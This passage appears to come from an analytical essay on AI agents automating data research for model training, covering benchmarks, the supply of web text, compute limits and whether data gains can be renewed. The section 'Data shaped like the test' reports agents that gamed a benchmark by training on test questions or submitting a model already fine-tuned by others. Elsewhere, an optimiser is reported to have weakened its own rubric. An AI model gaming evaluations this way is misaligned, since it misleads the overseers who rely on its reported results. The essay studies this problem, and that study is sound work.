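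*AutoDataBench* (Luo, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents could write single training tasks, such as a software problem with a program that checks the answer. A task counted as usable if it was new and the model being trained solved it in one to four of six attempts. With 45 minutes per task, no agent scored above 0.20 out of 1, mostly because the tasks were too easy or too hard. With 180 minutes, the best agent's score rose from 0.184 to 0.541, while its cost per usable task barely changed, from $11.88 to $12.62. A developer could therefore get more tasks by spending more, without hiring more experts. These costs exclude the compute used to test each draft on the model being trained.

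In *Autodata*, Kulikov, Whitehouse and colleagues at Meta (2026) used an agent to write legal questions for training a 4-billion-parameter model. The agent revised each question until a judge model found its difficulty suitable. The small model scored 0.280 before training, 0.377 after training on questions written in one pass, and 0.441 after training on the revised ones. A 397-billion-parameter model without this training scored 0.404. The gain was much smaller on an outside set of maths and physics problems, where revised questions added 1.0 point and existing synthetic ones added 0.7.

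### The stock of human text

AI researchers could select text faster than people, but they could not enlarge the existing web. The DataComp-LM pool holds 240 trillion tokens from crawls up to the end of 2022. If it grows by 3 percent a year, it will reach about 290 trillion in 2028.

Demand for tokens is growing much faster. At 20 tokens per parameter, a training run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, about the largest in 2025, would use 41 trillion tokens. The best number of tokens grows with the square root of compute, so it doubles each year if compute quadruples each year. At that rate, it would reach about 330 trillion in 2028, more than the whole unfiltered pool.

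The date is rough. Training for four epochs would postpone it by about two years, and using private collections would postpone it further, while strict filtering and overtraining would bring it forward. For example, RefinedWeb's filtering rules would leave 31 trillion tokens, which is already too few for a single pass in the 2025 run.

### Compute for experiments

AI systems could propose many more changes than people do, but testing each one takes compute. *AutoData* ran a 200-step search and trained four small models at each step. Training each model took about ten minutes, so the search took about 133 chip-hours. Testing the same 200 filters with the mid-sized DataComp-LM run would take 740,000 chip-hours. If AI researchers had ten times as many ideas and no more chips, they would have to run each test with a tenth of the compute or leave most ideas untested.

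Tests can use less compute. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026) describes training about 60 models to find a data mixture, each with roughly 0.5 billion parameters and trained on about 60 billion tokens. That takes up to 1.1 × 10²² FLOP in total, about twice the mid-sized DataComp-LM run. *FastMix* (2026) finds a mixture with one small model in 1.3 chip-hours, whereas RegMix used 512. But the method can use models with only 1 million parameters, and Chen and colleagues found that rankings of mixtures are much less reliable at that size.

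Writing data also takes compute. Meta's agent needed about five rounds for each legal question it accepted, and in every round several models wrote, answered or judged a draft.

### Small winners that fail in large runs

Small tests help only if the changes that do well in them also work in large runs. Ho cites Alex Paino, who helped pretrain OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many changes look good at small scale but not at large scale. Small tests can also make good ideas look bad. Ho thinks training for reasoning would probably have been a waste of time on a model as small as GPT-2.

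AI researchers can shrink the corpus along with the test run to find out when a strict filter would leave a large model short of text. But other effects of size may still appear only in large models, so researchers would need some large runs to check their results, even if the improvements themselves did not depend on scale. This weakens Ho's argument that data research could avoid the compute bottleneck.

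### Answers that nobody can check

A program can often check answers in maths and programming, but in other fields someone has to define a good answer. Luo, Wang and colleagues write that producing training tasks still requires experts, either to write the tasks or to maintain the system that generates them.

Meta's agent used rubrics instead, lists of points that a good answer should contain. For questions about computer science papers, it accepted a question only if a strong model scored at least 20 points higher than a weak one. This tests the question's difficulty but doesn't show that the reference answer is right. Kulikov and colleagues also had a program improve the agent's instructions, which raised the share of acceptable questions from 62.1 to 79.6 percent. One of the program's changes was to remove penalties for errors from the rubrics, because the penalties lowered the strong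 model's scores without separating the two models better. A system can therefore get better at meeting its own standard without producing more accurate data.

Some questions can be answered only by physical experiments or clinical trials, such as whether a new material is strong enough or a treatment works. Faster AI researchers would still have to wait for the results.

### Data shaped like the test

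An agent that makes many attempts to raise a score may find data that helps only on that test. Some agents in *PostTrainBench* trained on the test questions or submitted a model that someone else had already fine-tuned. Even without cheating, an agent can improve a model on only a narrow task. One agent raised a small Google model's score to 89 percent on a test of calling software functions. Google's own version scored 67 percent, but Google had trained it for general use.

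Ding and colleagues saw a similar problem when agents designed the reward for reinforcement learning. The design that scored highest on the maths test used in the search, at 52.4 percent, scored only 42.0 percent on MATH-500, which the agents had not used. A simple reward for correct answers scored 46.8 percent on MATH-500.

Researchers who make more attempts are also more likely to get a high score by chance. In Kang, Li and colleagues' image task, random selections averaged 31.9, but the best of ten scored 32.5. Automated research would make this problem worse unless developers kept some tests away from the agents.

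### One-time and renewable gains

Better selection from a fixed collection of text is a one-time gain. Suppose a new filter saves 1.3×, and each later filter adds half as much as the one before on a logarithmic scale. The total saving would never exceed 1.3² ≈ 1.7×, however many filters followed. Gains could continue if stronger models wrote better text, which then trained still stronger models. If each generation saved another 1.3×, five generations would save 3.7×.

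There is some evidence that stronger models write better data. When Kang, Li and colleagues let an agent rewrite examples with a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, the result after ten tries was 34.1, compared with 33.4 for a 2-billion-parameter one. But a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model gave only 32.8, and earlier experiments with rephrased web pages found little benefit from using large models to do the rephrasing. Training on the legal questions let a small model overtake a much larger one, but the larger model had no such training. The questions also came from a strong outside model, which a leading developer would not have.

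Meng, Du and colleagues ran a more direct test in which an agent running on the Kimi K2.6 model designed fine-tuning data for Kimi K2.6 itself. Before fine-tuning, the model solved 33 percent of a set of software tasks. After fine-tuning on the agent's datasets, it solved between 8 and 21 percent. A version trained for a single step on one tiny example, which should have changed almost nothing, solved 22 percent. Something in the training or testing set-up may therefore have lowered all the scores, so the experiment is weak evidence against renewable gains.

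A convincing test would run for several generations, with each model writing training text for the next without help from a stronger outside model. In each generation, researchers would train two identical models, one on the new model's text and the other on the same amount of text that the previous model had written from the same sources. They would count the compute used to write the text and score the trained models on tests that no agent had used to choose data. The gain would be renewable if the newer text kept saving compute in every generation, including in large models. If the multiplier fell to 1×, the gain would have run out, and if it fell below 1×, model collapse might be the cause. The closest experiment so far, Kim and colleagues' test of text from a model of the same size, stopped after one generation.
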